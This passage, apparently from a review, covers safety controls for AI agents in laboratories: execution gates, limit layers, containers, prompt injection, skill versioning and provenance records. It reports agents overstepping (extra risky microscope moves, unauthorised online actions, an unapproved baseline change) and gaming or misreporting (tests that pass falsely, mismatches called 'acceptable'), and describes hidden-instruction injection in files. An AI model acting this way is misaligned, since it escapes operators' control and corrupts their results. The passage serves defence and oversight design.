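Rebuilding seems the most powerful of the three, but neither Dong nor Maier reports how often AI reviewers catch errors this way. In the Moorfields eye study, six separate runs in two products built the cohort from the data, and all six excluded the same 184 eyes. A reviewer using the same model might well have confirmed the wrong number. Rebuilding an analysis also doesn't catch misleading interpretations of correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts in which the 936 agents reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect.

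A scientist can catch that last mistake without reading code because it is visible in the text. For faults in the code, she can ask the reviewer to support each criticism with evidence she can judge. If it flags the baseline, it can plot the raw spectrum with the old baseline and a wider one, and give the peak height for each. She then has to decide which baseline follows the background, which spectroscopists are trained to do.

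## Limits on instrument commands, files and data

A materials scientist who discovers a misplaced baseline can fit the peak again, because she still has the raw spectrum. She can't undo the damage if the agent drives a microscope tip into the sample, uses up the last of a reagent, deletes the only copy of a file or sends patient records to an outside server. She sees the plot or summary only after the harm is done, so checking it may prevent a repeat but not the first loss. Small risks also add up quickly over many commands. If each command had a one in a thousand chance of doing lasting damage, 500 commands would have a 39% chance of doing some.

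Sometimes nobody can predict what a command will do. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents prepared the tip of a microscope that images single atoms with a very sharp metal needle. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 applied the same 5-volt, one-millisecond pulse twice. The first pulse left the tip with several competing points, and the second sharpened it. The agent learned this by taking new images. Checking afterwards is good enough when another pulse can repair the tip, but a step that can't be repaired has to be checked before it runs.

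*Safe-SDL* (2026) points out that laboratory safety rules traditionally assume a person will be present to judge and step in at critical moments. That assumption fails when an agent works overnight. One replacement for on-site supervision is an execution gate, a component between the agent and the instrument that blocks every command unless a rule or a person has authorised it.

### A gate for a trapped-ion experiment

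*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a gate between an AI agent and the instruments of an experiment at Duke University. In the experiment, electric fields hold one calcium ion and one molecular ion in a vacuum, and lasers cool and probe them. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own control scripts instead of choosing from ready-made routines, but it has no direct connection to the instruments. The gate forwards a request only if it carries a valid authorisation token. The token covers the exact contents of that request, so the agent can't get approval for one script and run another.

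When the agent submits a script, the gate first scans the text for forbidden constructs, such as calls that would start other programs on the computer. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate machine. Software stand-ins replace the lasers, voltage sources and switches, and the simulator lists every hardware operation the script would perform. The gate compares each operation with limits that the operators have set for that device. A script that sends the values *v*₁, *v*₂, … to the devices *d*₁, *d*₂, … passes only if

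*L*(*dᵢ*) ≤ *vᵢ* ≤ *U*(*dᵢ*) for every *i*

where *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values allowed for the device. One violation blocks the whole script. If the script uses a device that has no limits on file, or the simulator can't reach a verdict, the gate blocks it and refers it to a person. That person can add limits or approve the single request.

Checking the simulator's list of operations is more reliable than checking the code line by line. For example, a loop might raise a laser's amplitude from zero in ten steps of 0.1 when the limit is 0.5. No line of the script contains an amplitude above the limit, but the simulator's list shows 0.6 after the sixth step.

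The operators keep the most hazardous equipment out of this process. The gate rejects any script that uses the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms is not connected to the agent, which is the safest arrangement because it doesn't depend on a check working.

The automatic approvals do not use a language model. The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a test set, so if everyday scripts resemble these, it probably rejects fewer than about 0.5% of them by mistake. Many false alarms would tempt scientists to switch the gate off. Wang and colleagues also tested the gate with scripts that tried to get around it, and found some gaps they have not yet closed.

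### What can go wrong within the limits

The gate protects hardware but, as Wang and colleagues state, does not check whether an experiment makes sense. A script could measure the wrong thing for an hour without exceeding a limit.

The protection also depends on the people who write the limits. Several channels can feed one laser beam, and their combined output can be too strong even when each channel is within its own limit. The gate catches this only if someone has set a limit on the combined output. The gate also stores its approvals to save time, so operators who tighten a limit have to cancel the old approvals by hand. Otherwise, a script that passed under the looser limit can still run.

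Commands that depend on measurements are harder to check. The simulator can't predict what a real measurement will return, so it assumes one answer and follows only that branch of the script. Its photon counter, for example, always returns zero. If a script raises the laser's amplitude to a forbidden 0.9 only when the counter detects light, that value never appears in the list. Checking every branch quickly becomes impractical, because *n* yes-or-no measurements can create 2*ⁿ* paths, more than a million for 20 measurements. The gate rejects scripts of this kind when it recognises them. The calibrations in the study didn't need such scripts, but experiments that must react to a measurement within microseconds do. For those experiments, a limit inside the device is safer, because it applies on every branch.

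Behind this gate, the agent built five stages of calibration, from cooling the ions to measuring how long the calcium ion keeps its quantum state. The operators started each stage with a short request and details such as the laser alignment and power. The agent needed no further advice on four stages. On the other, the operators told it to take more measurements per point and asked for a faster cooling sequence. The agent cut the sequence from about 80 milliseconds to 19 with similar results.

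A second task needed much more help. Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the ion, and the agent had to cancel this field with a coil. The simulator doesn't cover the coil's signal generator, so a person had to authorise commands to it. The ion's signal first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds without the correction, but lasted about 1.5 milliseconds with it. The team got the same figure by timing each measurement to the mains cycle, which is good evidence that the correction worked.

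But the agent kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped helping, and it repeatedly declared the job finished too early. It also fitted a standard decay curve to a signal that collapses and then revives. The operators noticed errors in the fits that would have exaggerated the result. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the scientific questions in fresh conversations, it answered correctly. They suspect that a long session keeps the model on its first approach, though they base this on a single campaign. None of these mistakes exceeded a limit, so the gate did not stop them, and the operators had to catch them by judging the results.

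### Turning written safety rules into guards

Numerical limits work for lasers and voltages, but much of what chemists know about safety is written only as sentences in manuals. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to translate these sentences into rules that software can apply while a laboratory robot works. For example, a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, becomes a short entry that lists the two substances, the actions concerned (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition to check and the response. Before each action, the software compares the relevant entries with the current contents of the containers, then allows, changes or blocks the action. A chemist who can't program could check most of an entry like this.

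When translating rules from sources it had not trained on, the model reproduced the condition exactly only 23.1% of the time. In a simulated laboratory, its guards still led to fewer unsafe events than the alternatives tested. The rate was 23.8%, compared with 39.5% for guards from the same model before training and 34.2% for guards from simple text matching. These figures compare one set of guards with another, so they don't show the improvement over having none.

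Another test gives a better idea of that. Yang and colleagues replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios.

| Guards in use | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Simple text matching | 34 |
| Trained model | 41 |
| Correct translations | 54 |

The trained model's guards missed 29 hazards. Translation errors account for 13 of these. The other 16 were hazards that the entries cannot describe, such as a reaction that heats itself up. The reported precision implies that the guards also flagged about seven of the 30 safe scenarios.

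All of this took place in simulation, where the software has an exact record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, a guard that relies on a mislabelled bottle would approve the wrong mixture.

A heater that stays below its temperature limit may still be dangerous after ten unattended hours. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a gate that keeps monitoring during long waits and shuts the experiment down safely if a step times out, but the gate's developers have not yet completed the hardware and safety tests.

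### Why limits belong in the control software

If a laboratory only tells its agent never to move a stage beyond 40 millimetres, the agent may misread the instruction or apply it wrongly. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend treating the agent as "a fallible operator" and setting limits on motor travel, speed and exposure in the control system or in the firmware, the software built into a device. If neither is possible, they recommend putting the checks in the code of the agent's tools.

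| Where the limit is | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | An agent that follows them | Misreadings and lapses |
| Code of the agent's tools | Every command through those tools | Scripts that open their own connection |
| Gateway between agent and control system | All software on the agent's side | Clients that connect by another route |
| Device firmware | Every command, including a person's | Dangers specific to the current experiment |

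The last row gives the reason for using several layers. A motor controller stores the motor's travel range but not the fact that this week's sample holder is 5 millimetres taller than usual, so someone has to add a tighter limit for this experiment in one of the layers above.

For the gateway, Du and colleagues suggest letting an agent read the instrument's settings by default but change only those its task requires. They also recommend a lock that only one program can hold at a time. Two programs can each send a permitted command and still ruin a measurement, for example if one moves the sample while the other scans it.

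Another way to reduce risk is to give the agent fewer, larger tools. An agent with a single tool for taking an image can't open the shutter at the wrong moment, but one that controls the motors, shutter and detector separately can. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a thin-film deposition agent that writes structured requests, which ordinary software turns into specific tool calls. Such an agent is easier to control than one that writes its own scripts, but it can't invent a calibration like the trapped-ion agent's.

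Some rules should only trigger a warning, because breaking them is sometimes the right decision. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another Advanced Photon Source agent, tested with GPT-5. Its tools reject motor positions outside a reasonable range, but if the agent takes steps in an unexpected order, it only gets a warning, which it may ignore. While focusing the microscope, the agent triggered this warning by correctly repeating a scan after the first plot showed no clear peak.

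*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform that is being tested at an X-ray beamline in California and has an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The platform's developers similarly do not count the agent or its tools as part of the safety system. Device controllers and separate safety hardware refuse unsafe commands, whether they come from a person or an agent. The platform also shows a confirmation prompt for large motor moves and gives visiting users' agents fewer powers than staff members' agents.

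Range limits can miss a command sent to the wrong motor. In May 2026, a scientist asked the Lightfall agent for a control panel to move samples between the entry chamber and the main vacuum chamber. The agent had to match the scientist's motor names to those in the control system. It marked one match as uncertain, but it assigned another control, "LL Z", to the wrong motor without warning. The scientist corrected both. If the second mistake had gone unnoticed, using "LL Z" would have moved the wrong motor, and the range checks would have allowed any move within that motor's range. A small test move with the cameras on can reveal such a mistake without anyone reading code.

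*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* reports that its chemistry agent, which proposes a whole series of measurements on one card, made 465 tool calls in its main session while running on Claude Opus 5. The software refused or deferred 12 requests, most of which were duplicates or came while the instrument was busy. No submission used an unapproved method. The agent once worked for eight hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples in that time.

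About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections for that campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The interface couldn't amend an approved plan, so the change went straight into the campaign record without approval. It did no harm in this case, but it was the campaign's weak point, because a limit protects little if people can change it without review. The team also didn't test the emergency stop during the campaign. A laboratory should test the stop during a harmless run before relying on it.

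### Agents that use vendor software through the screen

Commands are harder to check when an agent such as Owl-AuraID operates the instrument maker's program through the screen. A gate can read "set the voltage to 5" in a script, but what a mouse click does depends on which window is open and what is under the pointer. If an agent types "30" and presses Enter, the instrument may deliver a pulse of 30 milliseconds or 30 seconds, depending on the unit selected in a menu beside the box. To preview the result, a laboratory would need a copy of the maker's program that runs without the instrument.

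*The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (Leutner, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution for a microscope that images magnetic patterns. A researcher carries out a procedure once while software records the mouse and keyboard. The software later replays the recording with the values the agent requests. A fixed policy checks those values, including step sizes and pulse lengths, before they reach the microscope. Text recognition and image analysis then verify what appears on the screen.

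The team ran the system with GPT-6 Astra and two smaller OpenAI models. In one run, the agent turned magnetic stripes into small round structures called skyrmions. One of its pulses was within the limits but erased the skyrmions, so the agent had to create them again. Such damage can be reversed in a magnetic film but might be permanent in a living cell.

Leutner and colleagues call the system a work in progress and report no tests of its safety. A useful test would measure how often the screen check fails, for example by reading 1.0 as 10. The team plans to connect the microscope through a programming interface, which would remove this problem. A laboratory without this option can at least keep the vendor's limits switched on and give the agent an account with no access to service menus.

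### Agents that exceed their instructions

The best-known cases come from atomic force microscopes, which trace a surface with a tip on a tiny flexible arm called a cantilever. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, gave agents 100 tasks on a real microscope. When they told an agent running on GPT-4o only to change the cantilever, it also made potentially risky tip movements. It also performed extra actions in a task that called for taking an image and calculating friction. Mandal and colleagues called this "sleepwalking" and saw it in another model too.

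The agent's Python code controlled the microscope directly. The researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment and told the agent to use only documented functions. This makes the agent less likely to issue a forbidden command but, unlike a gate, does not block one.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem to respond better when they reach a limit. One of the 12 refusals in the chemistry campaign came when Claude Opus 5 tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent to act. The agent posted the request in the project's shared workspace and waited for the researcher instead of trying to get around the limit.

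Cheng and colleagues observed something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their system checks each command against a list of permitted ones, and they had withheld control of a motor's drive voltage for safety. In one run, the agent couldn't find a clean area of the sample within reach. It stopped and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip, which it couldn't do itself. The operator rotated the sample by hand instead, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes.

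An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within its permissions. When the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, nobody told the agent at first. It guessed that the motor had carried the tip off the crystal and onto the surrounding glue, so it ordered longer moves. If the motor had suddenly come free, the tip could have travelled much further than intended. In a later run whose instructions mentioned the jam, Claude Opus 5 made short moves and checked each one. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini received the same instructions but soon went back to long moves and failed the task.

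Current models still overstep outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents working on a hacking exercise took unauthorised actions online, according to Scientific American. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. A hacking exercise is more likely to prompt this behaviour than a calibration is, so the finding is weak evidence of how often it would happen at a microscope. There are also too few laboratory cases to estimate a rate. A laboratory with a gate can start to measure its own rate by counting the refusals and reading why each one happened.

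### Protecting files and data

An agent that can run code can usually do anything to a computer's files that its user can. Permission prompts offer limited protection because many people stop reading them, so limits on files should work even when nobody reads the prompts.

The main principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Du and colleagues recommend running an agent's code under a separate account with no special rights, in an environment that contains only the files and connections it needs. A common way to do this is to use a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The materials scientist's container might hold one folder of spectra that the agent can read but not change, and another for its results. A faulty clean-up command could then destroy the results, but not the spectra or her thesis.

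Read-only raw data also protect the analysis. Suppose a script subtracts a bad baseline and saves the result over the original spectrum. A plot of the "raw" spectrum would then show the altered numbers, and a second agent that rebuilt the analysis would start from them. Most checks that could expose the baseline error need the unaltered original.

The results folder needs a different kind of protection because the agent has to write to it. Snapshots, which are read-only copies of a folder taken at set times, can provide this. With hourly snapshots, an accidental deletion loses at most about an hour's work, provided the agent's account can't delete the snapshots too. If the agent changes an approved script, a user can also recover the approved version from a snapshot.

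Restoring a snapshot can't undo a disclosure. A container can block most network connections, but an agent that uses a hosted model needs at least one, through which it sends the model everything it reads. If it prints ten rows of a patient table to see the column names, those ten rows go to whoever runs the model. For confidential data, an institution can run a model on its own computers. Du and colleagues also advise that an agent should not switch to a backup model without telling the user, which matters for privacy if a different organisation runs the backup.

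Keeping the model in-house can reduce accuracy. In a test from early 2026, the developers of EAA asked models to read the position of a marker in an image. The hosted Gemini 3 Pro Preview was off by less than 5 pixels on average, while Gemma 3, which a laboratory can run itself, was off by about 43. Both models are now old. A laboratory can instead give the agent an invented table with the same columns, have it write the script, and then run the script on the real data where the agent can't see them.

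Du and colleagues recommend keeping passwords inside the tool that uses them, where the agent can't read them. Lightfall is less strict with outside programs. When one asks to connect, Lightfall prompts the user, and approval gives the program the user's own access for the rest of the session. Narrower access would limit the damage if the program were faulty or malicious.

### Hostile text and imported skills

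Language models don't reliably separate the data they read from the instructions they should follow. If someone hides an instruction to upload the whole folder in a downloaded file's comment field, the agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. When Wang and colleagues designed their gate, they assumed that text in an experiment log or error message could mislead the agent in a similar way, so the gate's checks don't rely on the agent's cooperation. The same approach works for files. If the container blocks the connection, the agent can't upload the folder even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction. Keeping jobs separate is also sensible, since an agent that sorts downloaded files rarely needs access to patient records.

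Imported skills combine both risks, because a skill can contain instructions for the model and scripts for the computer. Du and colleagues give the example of Pi, an open-source agent whose add-ons run with all the user's permissions. They say laboratories should review and restrict such code before connecting it to instruments. They also want a skill's scripts to use the same controlled tools as the agent, so that the skill can't bypass the limits by opening its own connection.

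Ordinary software packages carry the same risk. While building the sample-transfer panel, the scientist at the beamline asked the Lightfall agent to install an image-processing library in the platform's own software environment. Mandal and colleagues prevented their microscope agent from installing outside libraries, and when they asked it to install one, it failed as intended. This restriction is safer, but scientists often need a new library in the middle of an analysis. Installing it in a container first is a reasonable compromise.

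When the Lightfall agent writes an add-on, the platform automatically checks that the code is valid and loads properly, which catches broken code but not harmful code. Someone must review the add-on before other users receive it. A user who can't read code can't do that review herself, but she can stick to skills that her institution has approved, or run a known-answer test on a new one in a container with no network connection. The test might reveal a wrong formula, but it can't prove that the skill is harmless, because a malicious script may do nothing until it finds a password or a way onto the internet. She should therefore keep the skill in a restricted container even after the test.

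## Saved scripts and records of what was run

A restricted container limits the damage that a malicious skill can do, but a skill with no malicious intent behind it can still give a wrong answer every time someone uses it. Suppose a materials scientist measures one spectrum for each of 200 films. She can have an agent write a new script for each spectrum, or save one script and use it for all of them. If every new script has a 10% chance of a silent error, separate scripts give an average of 20 wrong results, scattered among the 200. One saved script gives the same average, but with a 90% chance that no results are wrong and a 10% chance that all 200 are.

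Saving the script is still the better choice, because a researcher can spend an afternoon testing one script but could never test 200 of them. If her tests catch 80% of errors and she fixes what they catch, the chance that she uses a faulty script falls from 10% to 2%.

### From one-off script to tested tool

Someone who knows the method has to check the script first. For the absorption spectrum, a spectroscopist could compare the baseline with the raw data for several films while a programmer reads the lines of code that set the baseline. They then specify the inputs (wavelength in nanometres and absorbance) and the outputs (the peak's height, centre and width, plus a plot of the raw spectrum with the baseline), and fix the version of every software package.

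Next they attach known-answer tests, such as simulated peaks with a height of 1 and a *σ* of 10, 20 or 30 nanometres. The script must return a height within 0.03 of the true value. The faulty script, whose baseline ends 30 nanometres from the centre, returns about 0.7 for the 20-nanometre peak and fails. A script whose baseline extends to 60 nanometres passes for the two narrower peaks but returns less than 0.9 for the widest, and the tool's description should state this limit. Later tasks call this version with new data, and the agent can change only the settings that its developers left adjustable.

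Du and colleagues describe a similar process at the Advanced Photon Source. An agent searched two years of archived data for failures in the monitors that track the electron beam's position, to find the units most in need of repair. After an expert checked the procedure, the team saved it as a skill that staff can rerun on request. Du and colleagues would save a procedure if the agent would otherwise have to work it out from basic commands every time. New code still makes sense for a question nobody has asked before.

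### What "validated" can mean

Deng and colleagues write that Owl-AuraID turns an analysis script into a skill "once validated", but they don't define a test that the script must pass. A researcher who approves the script by looking at her own plots can't tell whether it would handle a broader peak, or even whether those plots are right. A colleague who later finds the skill in the library may reasonably assume that someone checked both.

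Validation by results alone can be much more rigorous. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight projects in which people used coding agents to maintain, rewrite or build research software. In one, Philip Ewels had agents combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA sequencing into a single program, RustQC. He ran the old tools and RustQC on the same public data and looked for any difference in the output, without reviewing the code line by line. The initial work took days, but matching the old output took another month. Many mismatches appeared only with realistically large files, and the agent tended to call the remaining ones "acceptable".

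Tests written by the agent are a poor replacement for comparison with trusted programs like these. In another of the projects, James Ferguson used Claude Code to write a data-compression library and found that some of the agent's tests passed without being valid. He caught the faulty methods by reading the code. A saved skill should therefore state who checked it, what they compared it with and which kinds of data they used.

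### How one error reaches every later result

Suppose the materials scientist saves the script with the misplaced baseline and then studies how heating affects a film. Heating broadens the peak from a *σ* of 20 nanometres to 25 but leaves its height at 1. The script returns about 0.7 before heating and about 0.5 afterwards. She sees a clear but false decline in peak height, and every duplicate film shows the same result. Any other skill that uses the peak height will also be wrong. If a new script had analysed each spectrum, inconsistent results might have made her suspicious.

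A correct script can also become wrong when something it depends on changes. Suppose a script discards readings above 60,000 because the detector saturates at 65,535. If someone switches the detector to a mode that saturates at 4,095, the script no longer discards anything, and saturated readings enter the fit. Or the instrument's software might, after an update, record missing readings as zeros instead of blanks, and the script would treat those zeros as measurements.

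New software libraries can have the same effect. MHCflurry, another project in the field report, predicts which protein fragments a cell displays to the immune system. When its developers moved it from one machine-learning library to another, networks that looked identical gave different predictions, partly because the libraries had different default settings.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, warns that a skill can still be valid code after its assumptions stop being true. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that an outdated skill may produce no error log, so waiting for a crash is not enough to catch it.

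### Versions, expiry and rollback

Du and colleagues recommend managing skills like other production code. Each version gets a number, and an expert reviews it before release. The laboratory records who proposed a change, the evidence for it, the instrument concerned and the conditions under which the skill applies. It monitors the skill in use and can roll back to an earlier version. If someone corrects the records a procedure was based on, the laboratory should check the procedure again.

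An expiry rule can enforce such checks. The peak-fitting skill could expire after a year, or as soon as someone changes the detector mode, the file format or a package version. The agent could then not call the skill until it passed its tests. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes software that monitors skills for broken assumptions about their environment and identifies which one failed. The paper advises people to review suggested repairs before using them.

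Frequent repairs can damage a skill too. *SKILL-KD* (2026) followed an agent's rule about whether to include units in an answer. One edit kept the units for answers such as "10 mg", a later one dropped them if the question already stated them, and another changed the rule for currency. Each edit made sense for the latest case, but the agent couldn't see the earlier cases behind the rule. Rerunning every old test after each edit would help prevent this.

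*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) presents a library in which agents can run only the latest version of a skill. Older versions stay on disk so that people can replay earlier work, and a history file records every decision to accept or reject a change. Restoring an older version corrects only future analyses. If version 1.3 of a skill used the wrong baseline, the laboratory also has to find and redo every result from that version, which is possible only if each result is labeled with the version number.

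### What a record has to contain

A provenance record links each reported result to the data, code, settings and decisions that produced it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, argues that an agent's saved files are useful for an audit only if an independent person can reconstruct the run from them. Reconstructing the run that produced the height of one absorption peak would require the following.

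| Part of the record | Example | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The original spectrum, with a checksum that reveals changes | Start from the same measurements |
| Code | The exact script, including the agent's repairs | See what happened to the data |
| Software environment | Python and every package, with version numbers | Run the script with the same defaults |
| Model version | The agent's model and the date | Find other work by a model with a known fault |
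| Prompts | The whole conversation | Tell planned choices from those made after seeing a plot |
| Human decisions | "Approved baseline from 490 to 610 nanometres", with a name | Ask the right person about a choice |
| Failed runs | One crash and one fit that found no solution | See why the agent changed the script |
| Link from number to source | "Film 12, height: run 3, results file, row 1" | Find the run behind the number |

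Suppose the scientist's paper gives a peak height of 0.70 for film 12. An outsider follows the link to run 3 and sees that its baseline went from 520 to 580 nanometres, although the scientist had approved 490 to 610. The record of run 2 shows that the fit had found no solution, so the agent narrowed the range without asking. The outsider restores the approved range, gives the fitting routine better starting values and gets a peak height of 0.99.

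A complete record helps only if someone qualified examines it. All the links in this record work, so someone who checked only the links would accept 0.70. The outsider found the error because they compared the two ranges and knew that the narrower one cuts into the peak.

The link is also often wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, the 0.70 reported for film 12 might belong to film 21. Searching the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

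Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the text around a number fits its supposed source. Human labellers agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated, and most of the others were traceable too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a number is false. As in the 936-agent study, a number that matches its file can still come from a faulty analysis.

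### What tracing revealed in two software projects

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of strict record-keeping at Idaho National Laboratory. The team's program, TMAP8, simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion reactors, moves through materials. AI agents helped add two cases that compare the program's predictions with published experiments. Every change had to state how AI was involved, link to a description of its purpose and include a log of the session. A person other than the author then had to review it.

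In the first case, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left out a term for the repair of radiation damage at high temperatures, so the simulation overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The paper describing the model was ambiguous about this term, so tracing the equation back to its source might not have exposed the omission. Human review and extensive testing found it after automated checks alone had missed it.

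In the second case, Codex with GPT-5.4 had to read measurements off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the team eventually digitised the graph by hand. A record listing the agent's numbers as "digitised from the published graph" would have looked complete despite these errors.

The logs and about 70 saved changes preserve how the second simulation developed. But the AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions, so an auditor needs the raw logs. Readers of the stellar-spectrum project had mainly such a summary. Because the agents overlooked written instructions during long sessions, Bhave and colleagues recommend software that adds the log automatically whenever someone saves a change. They also warn that the same version of a model may give different output for the same input. Prompts can help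 explain a script but can't replace a saved copy of it.

Tracing the data step by step revealed more in another project from the field report. Agents were rewriting STAR, a widely used program that matches RNA fragments to a genome, and got stuck at about 90% agreement with the original. Ferguson then let the agent make both programs print what happened to individual fragments at each step, which showed where the programs diverged. One cause was that the new program had a ≥ where STAR has >, much like the cut-off error in the Moorfields study. Agreement eventually exceeded 99.8%, but the comparison covered only selected parts of the output. Later trials in a full analysis pipeline showed that the new program was adding 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average.

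### How often agent-made work runs again

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 programming tasks to Claude Code with Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts asked for programs that would run on a clean computer. Of the 300 programs, 205 (68.3%) ran with only the packages the agent had listed. The rate was 89.2% for Python and 44% for Java. Most failures came from mistakes in the code, such as wrong file paths, and about a tenth came from missing packages.

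The programs typically listed three packages but needed an average of 37 when they ran. If a record fixes the versions of only those three, the others can change before the next run.

These were general programs written by older models, so the rate for current scientific analyses may be quite different. The test also checked only whether each program ran, not whether its results were right.

Human-written research code is often hard to rerun, so it is a low standard for comparison. Li and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published R scripts in which 74% failed on their first run in a clean environment. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a different study, in which over 90% of published notebooks (documents that combine code and results) did not list the outside packages they needed. Neither figure is directly comparable with Vangala and colleagues'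 result, because the agents they tested had just written the code and had clear instructions to make it reproducible.

Agents can also help people rerun published work if the record is good. In *ReproBridge* (2026), coding agents first organised the code, software environment and instructions for machine-learning studies. Four models then each reproduced results with an average success rate above 90%. Removing the code or the environment setup reduced success the most. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes three reproductions in which different hardware changed the numbers, but the conclusions held wherever the original material was complete. Missing data prevented a full check of a genomics study. Because hardware can change the numbers, a record should also state how close a rerun must be to count as a match.

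### Who looks after the code

Even a well-tested program needs someone to keep it working. MHCflurry's developers switched it to the TensorFlow library in 2017, and later TensorFlow updates repeatedly broke parts of it. By 2020 they could upgrade only by using a compatibility mode. In early 2025, a developer tried to replace TensorFlow with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but gave up after converting one component. In early 2026, Claude Code and Codex took turns as author and reviewer and changed nearly 10,000 lines. The developers compared the new predictions with the old ones for 315 test cases and found only tiny differences. Agents can thus do maintenance that a small team had been unable to complete, though this team still spent a lot of time questioning the agents' work.

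Easy rewrites create maintenance problems. Li and colleagues warn that several similar versions of a program can divide its users and the experts who might check it, so that no version gets enough scrutiny. A rewrite can also miss conventions that only the original maintainers know. Talking to them early helps, but they may not want the new version. FastQC is a program that checks sequencing data. Its author did not want a rewrite to replace it, so Ewels added the same threefold speed-up to the original. STAR no longer had an active maintainer, so a community organisation with several contributors took over the new version.

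These are selected successes, mostly described by the people who did the work and published by a company that sells a coding agent, which makes their warnings about maintenance more persuasive. The summary version of OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) says that a separate rewrite needs a clear owner and a credible maintenance plan.

Each of a laboratory's saved skills needs an owner who can run the tests, understand a failure and withdraw a bad version. A scientist who can't read code can be responsible for the scientific definition of a peak-fitting skill, but she needs a named colleague to maintain the software. If that colleague leaves and nobody takes over, the laboratory should retire the skill the next time an instrument, file format or software library changes.

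## Responsibility and the rules of journals and regulators

If another laboratory can't reproduce a published peak height and asks why, one of the authors has to explain where the number came from, and correct the paper if it is wrong. The question may come long after the colleague who maintained the fitting script has left. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) lists three duties of scientists who use agents: answering such questions, overseeing the agents carefully, and disclosing what the agents contributed.

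An agent can't take over these duties. Resnik and colleagues argue that it doesn't qualify as an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds that an agent's explanation of why it chose a baseline may not reflect how it made the choice, and that the agent suffers no consequences if the explanation is wrong. Most people who write about this agree that humans are responsible, but they disagree about what a responsible author has to be able to do, especially if nobody on the team has read the code.

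### Understanding, testing or a named specialist

Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, argues that researchers should use AI-written code only if they could have worked out the underlying algorithm themselves, and should then verify every line. In computational biology, analytical decisions are often made in the code, so an author who can't follow it may not know what she is claiming. Auslander suggests testing whether a researcher can confirm that the code carries out a decision she had already made. If she can, the AI has only saved her time, but if she can't, she has handed the decision to the AI. A materials scientist who had chosen a baseline from 490 to 610 nanometres could pass this test for that step, but one who had never thought about the baseline would fail.

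In *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2026) likewise expect scientists to read the code and understand it well enough to defend the method, explain its limits and troubleshoot unexpected results. However, their tips focus on software that people will use more than once, not the many one-off scripts that conversation-first systems produce.

Reading the code doesn't guarantee that errors will be found either. In the test described earlier, four reviewers who had the code found only one of the planted errors. Even Auslander accepts some code that its user couldn't have written, such as a faster version of a known algorithm, if she can test it against a trusted version.

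Others put more weight on testing. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) says that agents are most efficient where someone can check the result against a criterion set in advance, and it leaves authors to decide how to review the work. On this view, an author can answer for unread code by showing which tests it passed. The best argument for this is that outsiders can repeat a test but can't verify that an author read a script attentively.

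A new scientific question may have no known answer to test against, and code can pass a test and still be wrong. Bridgeford and colleagues warn of "paper tests", which a model writes or alters so that the code passes, sometimes by inserting made-up data. An author who relies on tests should therefore be able to say which errors the tests would have exposed.

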